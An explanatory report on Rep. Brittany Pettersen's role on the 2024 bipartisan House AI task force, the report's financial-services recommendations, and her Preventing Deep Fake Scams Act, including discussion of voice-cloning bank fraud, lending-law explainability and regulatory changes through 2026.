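# Brittany Pettersen and the 2024 Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

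## What was the House AI task force, and why was Pettersen on it?

Brittany Pettersen is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. She has represented Colorado's 7th congressional district since January 2023 and sits on the House Financial Services Committee, which handles legislation on banking, securities, insurance and housing. In 2024 she was one of the 24 members of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (the House AI task force), a temporary group that the leaders of both parties set up to advise Congress on AI. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, with chapters on fifteen subjects, including financial services.

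Pettersen came to Congress after a decade in the Colorado legislature and is the first woman to represent Colorado's 7th District, according to Denver7's *Rep. Brittany Pettersen wins reelection to U.S. House*. The district includes populous cities near Denver and rural communities as far away as southern Colorado. She won her second term in November 2024, and it ends on 3 January 2027. The Colorado Democratic Party announced her nomination for a third in *Colorado Democrats Congratulate Brittany Pettersen on Winning Democratic Nomination for CD-7*. She has so far served only in the minority, but Democrats won control of the next House in November 2026, by 255 seats to 169 in the unofficial tally in The Green Papers' *2026 General Election*.

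### How the leaders chose the members

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) asked the group to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI and to consider what "guardrails" the country might need against present and future threats.

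The task force's members came from twenty committees, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). This spread had a practical purpose, since AI affects medicine, defense, farming, copyright and much else, and different House committees handle each of these. The two parties had equal numbers of members, so neither could outvote the other. This was less usual, because the majority party has more seats on most House committees.

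Johnson described the members as people "who have AI expertise and represent the relevant committees of jurisdiction". The announcement did not include reasons for choosing each member. Lieu had studied computer science, but Pettersen qualified through her committee work. She told Ark Valley Voice, a Colorado news site, that she was joining "as a representative of the Financial Services Committee". She had already introduced a bill on AI-enabled bank scams in September 2023 and joined the committee's AI working group in January 2024.

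Pettersen and French Hill, a Republican from Arkansas, are the only people on the membership lists of both the working group and the House AI task force. Each party's half of the task force therefore had one member already taking part in the committee's inquiry into AI in finance. This may also help explain why Pettersen was chosen. Neither leader described her and Hill as a link between the two groups, but the overlap fits the way she described her role.

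### Similar names, different bodies

Congress has had several AI groups whose names are easy to confuse, and Pettersen's 2023 bill would add another.

| Body | Who set it up, and when | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| The Financial Services Committee's earlier AI task force | The committee, in the 116th and 117th Congresses (2019 to 2023) | Ten hearings |
| Financial Services working group | Patrick McHenry, the committee's chair, and Maxine Waters, its senior Democrat, in January 2024 | Six roundtables and a staff report of 18 July 2024 |
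| House AI task force | Johnson and Jeffries, on 20 February 2024 | The report of 17 December 2024 |
| Proposed financial AI task force | Nobody yet; Pettersen's Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would create it | Nothing, unless the bill becomes law |

The Financial Services working group, which had six members from each party, looked at AI in finance in much more detail than the House AI task force had time for. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee described its meetings in *AI Innovation Explored* (2024). On 31 January and 6 February 2024, the members questioned eleven federal agencies and offices, including the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They asked how the agencies used AI, how the firms they supervised used it, and whether the agencies needed new powers. The group then held four sessions with companies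 and consumer advocates, on capital markets; housing and insurance; banks and nonbank firms; and national security and illicit finance. Some members also visited AI experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Most of the regulators said that using AI did not excuse a firm from any existing law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, told members that a lender that uses AI and cannot explain an adverse decision is violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The agencies disagreed about the need for new legislation. Some said they could manage without it, others thought it could help, and some warned that gaps in the law might appear as AI spread and grew more sophisticated.

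The Federal Reserve also warned of a "monoculture of models". If banks all buy their AI from the same few suppliers, a fault in one product can reach many banks at once, even though each bank looks sound when examiners check it alone. One regulator was particularly worried about smaller firms, which tend to rely on outside suppliers for AI that large banks can build themselves.

Many participants in the capital markets session, which included a securities exchange, a broker-dealer and an automated investment adviser, said they had used machine learning to analyze data for ten years or more. But firms said they were mostly still experimenting internally with generative AI, the newer kind that produces text and images.

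The staff ended with six takeaways for the committee. They advised it to:

- take the lead in overseeing AI in finance and housing
- make regulators enforce existing law, including anti-discrimination law, and look for gaps in it
- see that regulators have suitable tools for new products
- keep considering reform of data privacy law
- work with regulators to understand the effect of AI on jobs
- protect US leadership in the technology

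These are agenda items more than policies, so members who wanted strict new rules and members who wanted none could both have accepted them.

### How the task force worked, and what it could not do

The House AI task force had ten months for its work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). Its members heard from more than one hundred experts, in panels that each covered one subject. Four organizations sent witnesses to the financial services panel: Quantifind, which sells software for detecting financial crime; Capital One, a bank; S&P Global, which sells credit ratings and market data; and Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers. Three of the four were companies with a commercial interest in the use of AI, and none was a regulator. These witnesses alone are a narrow base for advice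 on a whole industry, but Hill and Pettersen also sat on the working group, which had heard from a much broader range of people.

The task force was advisory. It could not advance bills or bind the committees that could. A bill on bank fraud, for instance, still had to go through the Financial Services Committee, whatever the task force recommended. DLA Piper observed that the task force's members endorsed no specific legislation in the report, so even bills with sponsors from both parties, such as Pettersen's, received no endorsement.

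The leaders had hinted at a more ambitious report. In February, the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson promised guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". In December, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, mentioned principles and recommendations but not policy proposals. Lieu called the report "only the first step".

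Timing also limited the task force's effect. The members released their report seventeen days before that Congress ended. DLA Piper expected it to guide priorities in later years but to change little in the days that remained. At the press conference, Obernolte said it was unclear whether the task force would continue in the next Congress. He suggested that a new special committee might coordinate AI legislation as it moved through the standing committees.

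### The seven principles

The members set out seven principles that apply across all fifteen subjects:

- Identify whether an AI issue is new. Before legislating, Congress should work out whether AI has created a problem or has only altered one that existing law already covers.
- Promote AI innovation. The United States leads in AI, and policy should help it to stay there.
- Protect against AI risks and harms. These include accidents and flaws in AI systems as well as deliberate misuse.
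- Empower government with AI. Federal agencies should use the technology to improve their own work, and do so responsibly enough to earn public trust.
- Affirm a sectoral regulatory structure. Existing regulators should handle AI in the industries they know.
- Take an incremental approach. Congress should legislate in steps and revise its laws as AI changes.
- Keep humans at the center of AI policy. Lawmakers should judge AI by its effects on people, including those whose work it changes.

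Few members of either party would object to most of this list. But the principles on sectoral regulation and incremental lawmaking rule out some approaches, and Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) calls them the report's "two key philosophies."

Sectoral regulation leaves AI to each industry's existing regulator, under the powers it already has, rather than creating a single AI law or agency for the whole economy. Obernolte gave examples of this already at work. The Food and Drug Administration rules on AI in medical devices and had, by his count, issued nearly 1,000 permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration deals with autonomous vehicles, and the Federal Aviation Administration with AI in aviation. By the same logic, an AI system that scores loan applicants falls under the lender's usual regulators, who apply the same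 lending law that governs a human loan officer. Obernolte called this approach "regulating outcomes, not tools", and contrasted it with that of countries, which he did not name, that had built new bureaucracies for AI and required licenses across the board.

The case for the sectoral method is that a bank regulator already knows lending, which a new AI agency would have to learn. But the method works only if the bank regulator can also learn about AI, and the working group had heard evidence that this might be difficult. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had said its budget limited its regulation of AI, and other agencies had described tight funding and difficulty attracting technical staff. Obernolte accepted part of the objection, saying that agencies might need more money, more technical talent and federal standards for evaluating AI.

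Coverage is a harder problem because no single sector's regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model, which can draft a contract, write software and help a criminal imitate a customer's voice on the phone to a bank. A bank regulator supervises the bank, not the caller. Obernolte, using cybertheft as an example, argued that such acts are already crimes, so Congress should strengthen law enforcement instead of writing new prohibitions. That approach deals with the offender after the crime but leaves open what, if anything, the model's developer should have to do beforehand.

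Under the incremental approach, Congress picks a problem it understands, passes a law aimed at that problem, checks whether the law works, and amends it as the technology changes, rather than trying to settle AI policy in one large statute. The members wrote that Congress should respond "in a targeted, achievable manner" and regularly evaluate its own policies. Obernolte and several colleagues singled out non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their agreement, as a harm that called for faster action.

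This caution is reasonable because a detailed statute about the AI systems of 2024 could have been out of date within a year or two. But the principle has a weakness, which is that it sets no timetable, so a Congress that passed nothing could claim for quite some time to be proceeding incrementally. Fox News made the point about timing in its headline, *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*.

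### Why accounts of its size differ

Published descriptions of the report differ on its length and number of recommendations. Both differences come from the report itself. Its opening letter gives 85 recommendations, but its body contains 89. The law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives 85, while DLA Piper and *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) give 89. All three give 66 key findings. Bloomberg Government reported more than 150 findings and recommendations, which is correct on either count.

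The report's page numbers go up to 253, but the file has 273 pages because twenty are outside that numbering. Iyer and Hendrix give the length as 253 pages, and DLA Piper gives it as 273. Fox News rounded it to 250 in its headline and "nearly 300" in its story.

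## What has Pettersen said about AI and the task force's work?

Pettersen has discussed AI mainly as a tool for fraud. She has also talked about elections, competition with China and the drawbacks of leaving AI law to the states, but the AI bill she has sponsored in two successive Congresses is about bank scams.

### From the appointment to the report

When Pettersen joined the task force in February 2024, she warned about deepfakes in elections and "bank fraud perpetuated by high-tech scams". A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something. In her statement, which Ark Valley Voice published, she said policies must "keep up" for the country to continue leading in AI while protecting its financial system.

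When the report came out in December, Pettersen said AI posed serious threats, "from fraud and identity theft to election integrity and more", nearly the same list she had given before. Elections were not one of the report's fifteen subjects, but its chapter on content authenticity covered deepfakes.

In the same statement, which appears in Colorado Politics' *US House task force releases report on AI regulation*, Pettersen called the report "a blueprint for Congress to enact policies" that would make use of AI while ensuring "strong guardrails and consumer protections". "Blueprint" was the task force's own word. It appears in the task force's description of the report in Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) and in a release from the Office of Valerie Foushee (2024), a North Carolina Democrat who also served on the task force.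 Pettersen's use of the word is therefore weak evidence of her own opinion of the report. Her mention of consumer protections is probably a better guide, since it fits what she had been saying since 2023.

Pettersen went further in an interview for the same Colorado Politics article, dated 27 December 2024. Her main worry was China. "I don't want a future where China's leading on AI," she said. She wanted Congress to produce "comprehensive, pragmatic, bipartisan solutions", and said it "cannot matter" which party has the majority. Republicans were about to control the House, the Senate and the presidency, so a Democrat who wanted influence over AI law had a practical reason to hope the work would stay bipartisan.

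The reporter mostly paraphrases the rest of the interview. The reporter wrote that Pettersen admitted a "dysfunctional congress" and the election season had been obstacles for the task force, but only the words "dysfunctional congress" are quoted in that sentence. The reporter also wrote that she was confident AI would remain a priority under the Trump administration.

Her position on state laws is the least certain. According to the reporter, Pettersen "and other Colorado members of Congress" agree that federal AI legislation is far more effective than "patchwork" measures passed by the states. The article doesn't quote Pettersen directly on the subject or make clear which of them used the word "patchwork". The reporter's sentence is reasonable evidence that she would prefer a federal law to fifty state ones. But the interview doesn't show whether she would still object to blocking state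 laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them.

### How the co-chairs' emphasis differed

Obernolte and Lieu said more at the release about how Congress should proceed. Obernolte favored many small AI bills over one large one, in line with the report's incremental principle. Lieu called the report a first step and, in a press statement, a "foundation" for American leadership in AI and for "appropriate guardrails to protect Americans".

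Pettersen paired leadership with guardrails, much as Lieu did. She stood out more for naming specific harms, above all fraud, and for naming China as the rival.

When Pettersen called for "comprehensive" solutions, she may have meant one broad AI law, which would conflict with Obernolte's preference for small bills, or a series of laws that together cover the subject. Her own bill fits Obernolte's approach because it deals with one industry and one kind of harm, and provides only for a study.

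### What the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would do

Pettersen introduced the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2023) with Mike Flood, a Republican from Nebraska, on 28 September 2023, five months before she joined the task force. The bill's opening findings describe how such a scam could work. Many banks offer voice banking, partly for security, and social media has made it easier to find recordings of people speaking. A criminal could use AI to imitate a customer's voice from one of these recordings and get into the account.

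The bill would respond by creating a temporary body, the proposed financial AI task force. It would have seven members, each of whom could send a deputy:

- the Secretary of the Treasury, as chair
- the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks
- the chair of the Federal Reserve
- the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits
- the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
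- the chair of the National Credit Union Administration
- the director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that works against money laundering

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, these officials would have to ask the public for comments. They would also have to consult banks and credit unions of different sizes, outside suppliers that use AI to serve those institutions, and AI experts. Their report to Congress would be due within one year of enactment, and the body would close 90 days after issuing it.

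In the report, the officials would describe how banks and credit unions already protect themselves and their customers from fraud that uses AI. They would give standard definitions of terms such as "machine learning" and "deep fakes", and explain how criminals might use AI to steal data, identities or money. They would also list best practices for financial institutions and recommend laws and regulations.

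Despite its title, the bill would not directly prevent any scams. It does not require banks to change how they identify callers or to repay customers who lose money. It creates no new crime or penalty for scammers, and it gives regulators no new powers over them or the banks. Congress and the agencies could ignore the recommendations. Flood described the bill as a "first step".

There is still a decent case for a study. The regulators who met the Financial Services working group in early 2024 disagreed about whether they needed new legislation, and a joint report would require them to examine the same evidence and make recommendations together. A small credit union that can't afford its own AI specialists might get more from a list of best practices than from a new legal duty it doesn't know how to meet. AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, endorsed the bill, saying it would help the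 industry and its regulators understand AI well enough to act before harm is done.

The choice of members is a more serious weakness. All seven come from financial agencies, but a scam often begins outside the financial system, with a phone call, a text message or a contact on social media. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, would have no seat. Nor would the Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumers' fraud reports, or the Justice Department, which prosecutes fraud. The bill doesn't name phone companies, social media companies or consumer groups among those the officials must consult, although the officials could choose to consult them.

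The bill also leaves unclear how far it covers scams that deceive the customer rather than the bank. When a criminal imitates a customer's voice to get the bank to release money, the customer hasn't authorized the payment, but a customer who is persuaded to send money to a criminal imitating a grandchild has. Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans’ report calls for coordinated approach* (2026) explains that banks generally aren't legally liable when a customer is deceived into authorizing a payment, and that the consumer usually bears the loss.

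Pettersen has spoken about both, but the bill's findings focus on criminals getting into accounts, and the word "scams" appears only in its title. The officials could still read "fraud" broadly enough to cover the grandchild case, and their report would be much less useful if they did not.

### Two Congresses, no vote

The House sent the 2023 bill, H.R. 5808, to the Financial Services Committee on the day Pettersen introduced it. By July 2024 it had five more cosponsors, three of them Republicans, according to LegiScan's page on the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill, so Pettersen had to reintroduce it.

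Pettersen and Flood introduced the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025), H.R. 1734, on 27 February 2025, with the same provisions as the earlier bill. The first cosponsors in the official record include Suzanne Bonamici and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two Democrats who had served with Pettersen on the task force.

"Scammers are already using artificial intelligence to impersonate loved ones," Pettersen said in her office's release, *Reps. Pettersen, Flood Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Address Bank Scams*. The bill's 2025 findings, unchanged from 2023, described what criminals "could" do with deepfakes, but Pettersen was now talking about a crime already under way. Her office also linked the bill to the task force, writing that the task force's report had found an increase in AI-enabled fraud and had called for legislation against deepfake scams, though the task force had endorsed no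 specific bill.

On 18 June 2025, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*, S. 2117, which went to the Banking Committee. In the statement MeriTalk reported, Husted's main example was a scammer who impersonates a victim's relative to get money.

Pettersen's bill, H.R. 1734, got as far as hearings in the House. Congress Docket's *Unlocking the Next Generation of AI in the U.S. Financial System* links it and two other bills to a Financial Services subcommittee hearing on AI in finance on 18 September 2025. Under one of the others, the AI PLAN Act, the departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce would report on the risks from AI in financial crime. The other, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would let firms test AI under a regulator's supervision. The full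 committee held another hearing in December 2025, and H.R. 1734 was again among the related bills, according to Policy Soup's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*.

On 13 May 2026 the committee approved the other two bills and sent them to the full House. The votes were 52 to 0 on the AI PLAN Act, as Mass Insider (2026) reported, and 33 to 19 on the testing bill. The committee also approved a bill for a study of fraud-detection technology, by 52 to 1. Pettersen's bill was still in committee on 23 June 2026, when Legisletter's *H.R. 1734* listed its referral sixteen months earlier as the latest action. The Senate version had not moved by mid-June either, according to WTFVote's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*.

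The overlap between the two bills may be part of the reason, since members who had approved one report on AI and financial crime might see little need for a second. Party probably mattered too, since Republicans controlled the committee and were the lead sponsors of both bills that advanced from the September hearing. Opposition to studying AI fraud is very unlikely to be the reason, because the vote for a similar study was 52 to 0.

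The AI PLAN Act would overlap with Pettersen's bill enough to weaken the case for hers, but would not fully replace it. The Act gives the work to three departments and leaves out the independent bank regulators, who know the most about how banks check their customers' identities.

The committee's Republicans later supported the general idea of a federal task force on fraud. Their staff report, *Fighting Back* (House Financial Services Committee, July 2026), recommends "coordinated, interagency Task Forces" to combat fraud and scams. These would disrupt criminal schemes and work with private companies and foreign governments, whereas Pettersen's task force would write a report and close. The staff recommended that Congress pass the AI PLAN Act to provide for a study of AI in financial crime.

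H.R. 1734 and S. 2117 will expire if they do not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A supporter would then have to introduce the bill for a third time.

### The fraud figures

Pettersen's February 2025 release stated that consumers had reported losing more than $10 billion to fraud in 2023, nearly 15 percent more than the year before. That figure comes from the Federal Trade Commission. For 2025, the commission's total was $15.9 billion, up about 28 percent from 2024, based on over three million reports.

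These totals cover all fraud, whether or not it involved AI. Investment scams made up $7.9 billion of the 2025 losses and imposter scams $3.5 billion. The imposter category is the closest to what Pettersen describes, but a criminal can impersonate someone without a deepfake. In December 2025, for example, an Arkansas school district wired $3.2 million to criminals who had posed as its building contractor, using an email address that differed from the real one by one letter. The district later recovered most of the money.

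The figures also include only the losses that victims report. The committee's staff cite an estimate of $196 billion with unreported losses included, more than twelve times the reported total. The official figure could therefore change if victims became more or less willing to report, even if fraud stayed level. The rise since 2023 supports Pettersen's view that fraud is a large and probably growing problem, but it can't show how much of the growth is due to AI.

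### Colorado's AI law, and later work

In May 2025, Pettersen signed a letter asking Colorado legislators to delay the state's 2024 act on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending from February 2026 to January 2027. The other signers included Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet and Representative Joe Neguse, all Democrats. They sent the letter hours after a bill to revise the law failed, according to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025). They wanted time for a framework that would protect privacy and fairness "without stifling innovation or driving business away from our state". The legislature later approved a shorter delay, to 30 June 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

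Pettersen's signature on the letter shows that she thought Colorado's AI law needed more work, but not whether she supported federal preemption, meaning the overriding of state law by federal law. The signers disagreed about preemption. House Republicans were then trying to block state AI regulation for ten years. KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) reports that Polis supported a federal pause of several years, while Weiser opposed the ten-year ban. Colorado's other senator, John Hickenlooper, declined to sign the letter because he thought it could be unhelpful for members of Congress to involve themselves in state matters.

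Pettersen has also continued to work on fraud outside the AI bills. She is a sponsor of the *Romance Scam Prevention Act* (2025), which the Energy and Commerce Committee sent to the full House in June 2025. Her deepfake bill did not get that far. In December 2025, Jeffries set up a Democratic commission on AI and promised "key roles" to Democrats who had served on the task force, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission* (2025) from Zoe Lofgren's office. Pettersen was one of those task force members.

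None of the statements described here addresses risks from much more advanced AI, such as systems that people can no longer control. Pettersen may have discussed these risks in a hearing or another interview. The statements here were about bank fraud, a House report and a state law, so the omission is not evidence of whether she is worried about such risks.

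## What does the report say about AI in financial services?

The report's chapter on financial services, on pages 221 to 238, contains six findings and six recommendations. The task force's members wanted financial firms to adopt more AI and existing consumer protections to keep applying when they did. None of the recommendations would create a new duty for banks or a new crime.

The findings mostly describe the industry. Financial firms have used AI in some form for decades, and the members thought it could bring financial products to more people. They also found that AI in finance depends on good, secure data, that some regulators use it to catch wrongdoing, and that small firms can be at a disadvantage in adopting it.

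The recommendations are easier to follow when grouped by the people they would affect. For firms, the task force wanted Congress to:

- foster conditions in which financial companies can adopt AI responsibly
- make sure that regulations do not keep small firms from adopting it

For regulators, it wanted Congress to:

- encourage agencies to build up expertise in AI, and give them the resources to do so
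- support principles-based regulation, which can adapt as the technology changes
- consider "sandboxes" in which regulators could experiment with AI

For customers, there was one recommendation, which was to maintain protections for consumers and investors when firms use AI in finance and housing.

*Congressional task force recommends favorable regulatory environment for AI adoption* (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), published by the American Bankers Association, opens with the two recommendations for firms. A consumer group would probably have started with the last recommendation, which is to "maintain" protections. That recommendation is modest, though, and it assumes that the protections in force in December 2024 were good enough and would stay in force.

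Principles-based regulation states the outcome a firm must achieve without prescribing the technology. For example, a rule that lenders must give refused applicants the true reasons applies equally to a loan officer and an AI model. Such rules last longer than technical ones, but they can be harder on small firms. A large bank can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what a rule requires of its software, while a small credit union might prefer a checklist. The task force recommended both principles-based rules and help for small firms, and these two recommendations could conflict.

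### How many financial firms use AI

The claim in the chapter that more than 75 percent of financial firms use AI comes from a 2022 survey by Nvidia. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, so it benefits when companies believe their rivals are using AI. The survey is also too old to show much about the use of generative AI, because ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022.

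The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority have a better figure, though only for British firms. In their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 75 percent of firms said they were using AI, up from 58 percent in the 2022 survey, and another 10 percent planned to within three years. The task force's number was therefore plausible by the time it appeared, at least if American firms resemble British ones.

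None of these percentages measures how much a firm relies on AI. A bank that has used machine learning to spot stolen cards since the 1990s counts the same as one that gave its staff a chatbot last month. Gorfine (2025) made a similar point in testimony to the House, saying that AI in finance "is not new" and that its impact has increased over time.

### Skewed data and shared models

The task force was concerned that AI could discriminate in lending and housing because of the data used to train it. For example, a lender might train a model on its past loans. If its staff used to turn down most applicants from certain neighborhoods, the model has few examples of people there repaying and may score new applicants from there as risky. Removing race from the data doesn't reliably fix this, because a postal code or a shopping pattern can stand in for race. The lender may not intend to discriminate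 or know that it is doing so.

Housing has similar problems. SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $2 million to settle a Massachusetts lawsuit. The tenants who sued said its scores gave no weight to housing vouchers, which pay much of the rent, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing.

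Better data can also help people whom older methods exclude. Someone who has never had a credit card may have no credit score, but a model that uses ten years of rent payments could identify that person as a safe borrower. This is a good argument, and the main one, for the finding that AI can widen access. Whether a particular model widens access or repeats past refusals depends on its data and on whether anyone tests the results.

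Legal protection against accidental discrimination has become less secure since the report. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking policy falls more heavily on one group without good reason. Most bias from skewed data would be of this kind, so maintaining existing protections would protect people much less if the regulator narrows them.

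Shared models make such errors worse. The chapter's concern is close to the Federal Reserve's warning to the Financial Services working group about a "monoculture of models". An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can try another, but if all the lenders buy the same model, they will all refuse that person. In markets, firms with the same model may all try to sell the same asset at once and push its price down further.

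Firms that share an algorithm for choosing among candidates can also make worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than the method each would have used alone. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two computer scientists, showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In the British survey, the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models made up 44 percent of all those that firms named, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

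### A loan refused by a model that nobody can explain

Suppose a lender rejects a loan application based on a model that uses several hundred facts about the applicant. When the applicant asks why, the lender's staff don't know.

The task force relied on existing law for this case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, and under Regulation B a lender can't simply answer that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB reads the Act as applying these duties in full when the lender uses AI. The chapter cites this reading, which the bureau had also given the Financial Services working group.

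The CFPB had published this reading in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A lender is not excused because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", in the words quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau said that lenders could not pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that was not the real reason.

The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, less than five months after the report came out. The circular was one of 67 guidance documents covered by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB also withdrew the second circular, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025).

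The Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons after the withdrawal. The bureau did not say that its reading of the Act had been wrong, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau did not question the content of any of the documents in its notice. The bureau said it withdrew them because of a general policy against issuing guidance, and that it would consider reinstating some. In a separate article, NCLC (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

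A refused applicant therefore has much the same legal right as in 2024, but less official support for it. A lender can now argue that its model is too complex to explain without contradicting a current CFPB statement, although it would still have to reconcile that argument with the wording of the statute. The applicant may have to sue to find out who is right. This is a weakness in the task force's reliance on existing law, because an agency can withdraw its interpretation of a law far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

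The two circulars also leave a technical problem unresolved. Lenders can use software to estimate which facts contributed most to a model's decision. But in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that common methods often give different answers about the same decision. One method might point to the applicant's debts and another to a recent change of job. The lender could then send a specific reason in good faith without knowing whether it was the true one. A simpler model, whose workings staff can read directly, avoids the problem but is sometimes less accurate.

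### A cloned voice at the bank

In the second case, described in the findings of Pettersen's bill, a criminal uses a cloned voice to get past the bank's identity checks and empties the account.

Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, showed in February 2023 that the first part was possible. He cloned his own voice with a cheap online service and played it to the automated phone line of Lloyds Bank in Britain. After several attempts, the cloned voice and his date of birth got him into his account, where he could hear his balance and recent payments. He didn't try to steal anything, so the experiment didn't test the bank's later checks on payments.

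The task force looked mainly to technology to counter fraud. AI can help detect it as well as commit it, and one defense in the chapter is the liveness check, which tests whether a real person is present. A bank might ask the caller to repeat a random phrase. This stops a criminal who has only a recording, but not one whose software can say any phrase in the customer's voice within a second or two. To catch that software, the bank needs a detector that recognizes artificial speech from small traces in the sound.

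Detectors of this kind have performed poorly on new fakes. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested them on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Openly available audio detectors performed 48 percent worse than they had on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voice recognition as a way to prove identity.

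Banks also have defenses that don't depend on the sound of a voice, such as calling the customer back on a known number, requiring approval in an app, or delaying a large payment to a new recipient. AI is probably more useful here, because a model that detects unusual payments can stop a transfer no matter how good the voice imitation is.

The chapter sets no rule on who bears the loss if these defenses fail, so that also depends on existing law. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally limits a customer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers if the customer reports them promptly. Many wire transfers fall under state law instead, and the customer can bear the loss if the bank acted in good faith and followed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. Liability for these transfers could therefore depend on whether a voice check still meets that standard.

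Who bears the loss affects prevention as well as fairness. A bank has more reason to replace a weak voice check if it has to repay its customers than if it can pass on the loss. The task force's preference for technology over new rules would have been more convincing if the report had explained what would make banks buy the technology.

### Why small firms fall behind

The task force said that small firms adopt AI more slowly because they have less money to spend on it, less data to train it with and fewer staff who understand it. As a result, they depend more on outside vendors.

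The data shortage is particularly serious for fraud. A national bank sees thousands of attempts at each type of fraud and can train a model on them, but a credit union with one branch may see a new scam only when it hits one of its members. The Treasury Department described this problem in a March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity and encouraged institutions to share more fraud data. It also warned that the technology gap between large and small institutions was growing, according to PYMNTS's *AI’s Growing Role in Finance Brings Opportunity and Risk, House Panel Finds*.

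Buying a model from a vendor solves part of the problem, since the vendor can learn from many clients. But the credit union is still responsible for obeying lending law, even if the vendor won't disclose how the model works. If the credit union refuses a loan, it may have to explain a decision that only the vendor can investigate.

The recommendation on small firms addresses only one possible obstacle, regulation. Lighter rules could save a credit union some money on compliance, but they wouldn't give it more fraud data or the bargaining power to demand explanations from a vendor. Shared data and standard contract terms would probably help small firms more, but the six recommendations include neither.

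### Sandboxes and the commodities regulator

In a regulatory sandbox, companies usually test new products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The task force instead recommended a sandbox in which regulators would experiment with AI themselves. For example, a bank examiner could run a model on old loan files with known problems and see which problems it missed.

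The two versions carry different risks. If a company tests a lending model on real applicants under relaxed rules, some of them may be treated unfairly. An agency that tests a model on old records puts no borrower at risk, and its staff learn how such systems fail. The task force's version fits well with its recommendation on expertise. It is not an endorsement of bills that would let companies test AI products, which is a separate idea with the same name.

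In its chapter on agriculture, rather than the one on financial services, the report recommends that Congress keep reviewing whether the principles-based rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) deal adequately with risks particular to AI. The CFTC regulates futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat or oil. The agriculture committees still oversee the agency because these markets grew out of farmers' need to fix a price for their crops in advance.

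### How Pettersen's account compares with the text

When Pettersen reintroduced her bill in February 2025, her office made two claims about the report. The first was that it had found an increase in "AI-enabled attacks and fraud". This is fair, as the chapter mentions an increase in attacks that use AI. In November 2024, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network also said that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often in the form of false identity documents.

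The second claim was that the report had called for legislation "to crack down on costly deep fake scams". None of the six recommendations on financial services calls for such legislation. The nearest support is in the chapter on intellectual property, where the task force recommended that Congress appropriately counter the growing harm from AI-made deepfakes, and in the chapter on content authenticity, where it advised Congress to address demonstrable harms, examine the laws that already apply, and make sure victims have the tools they need.

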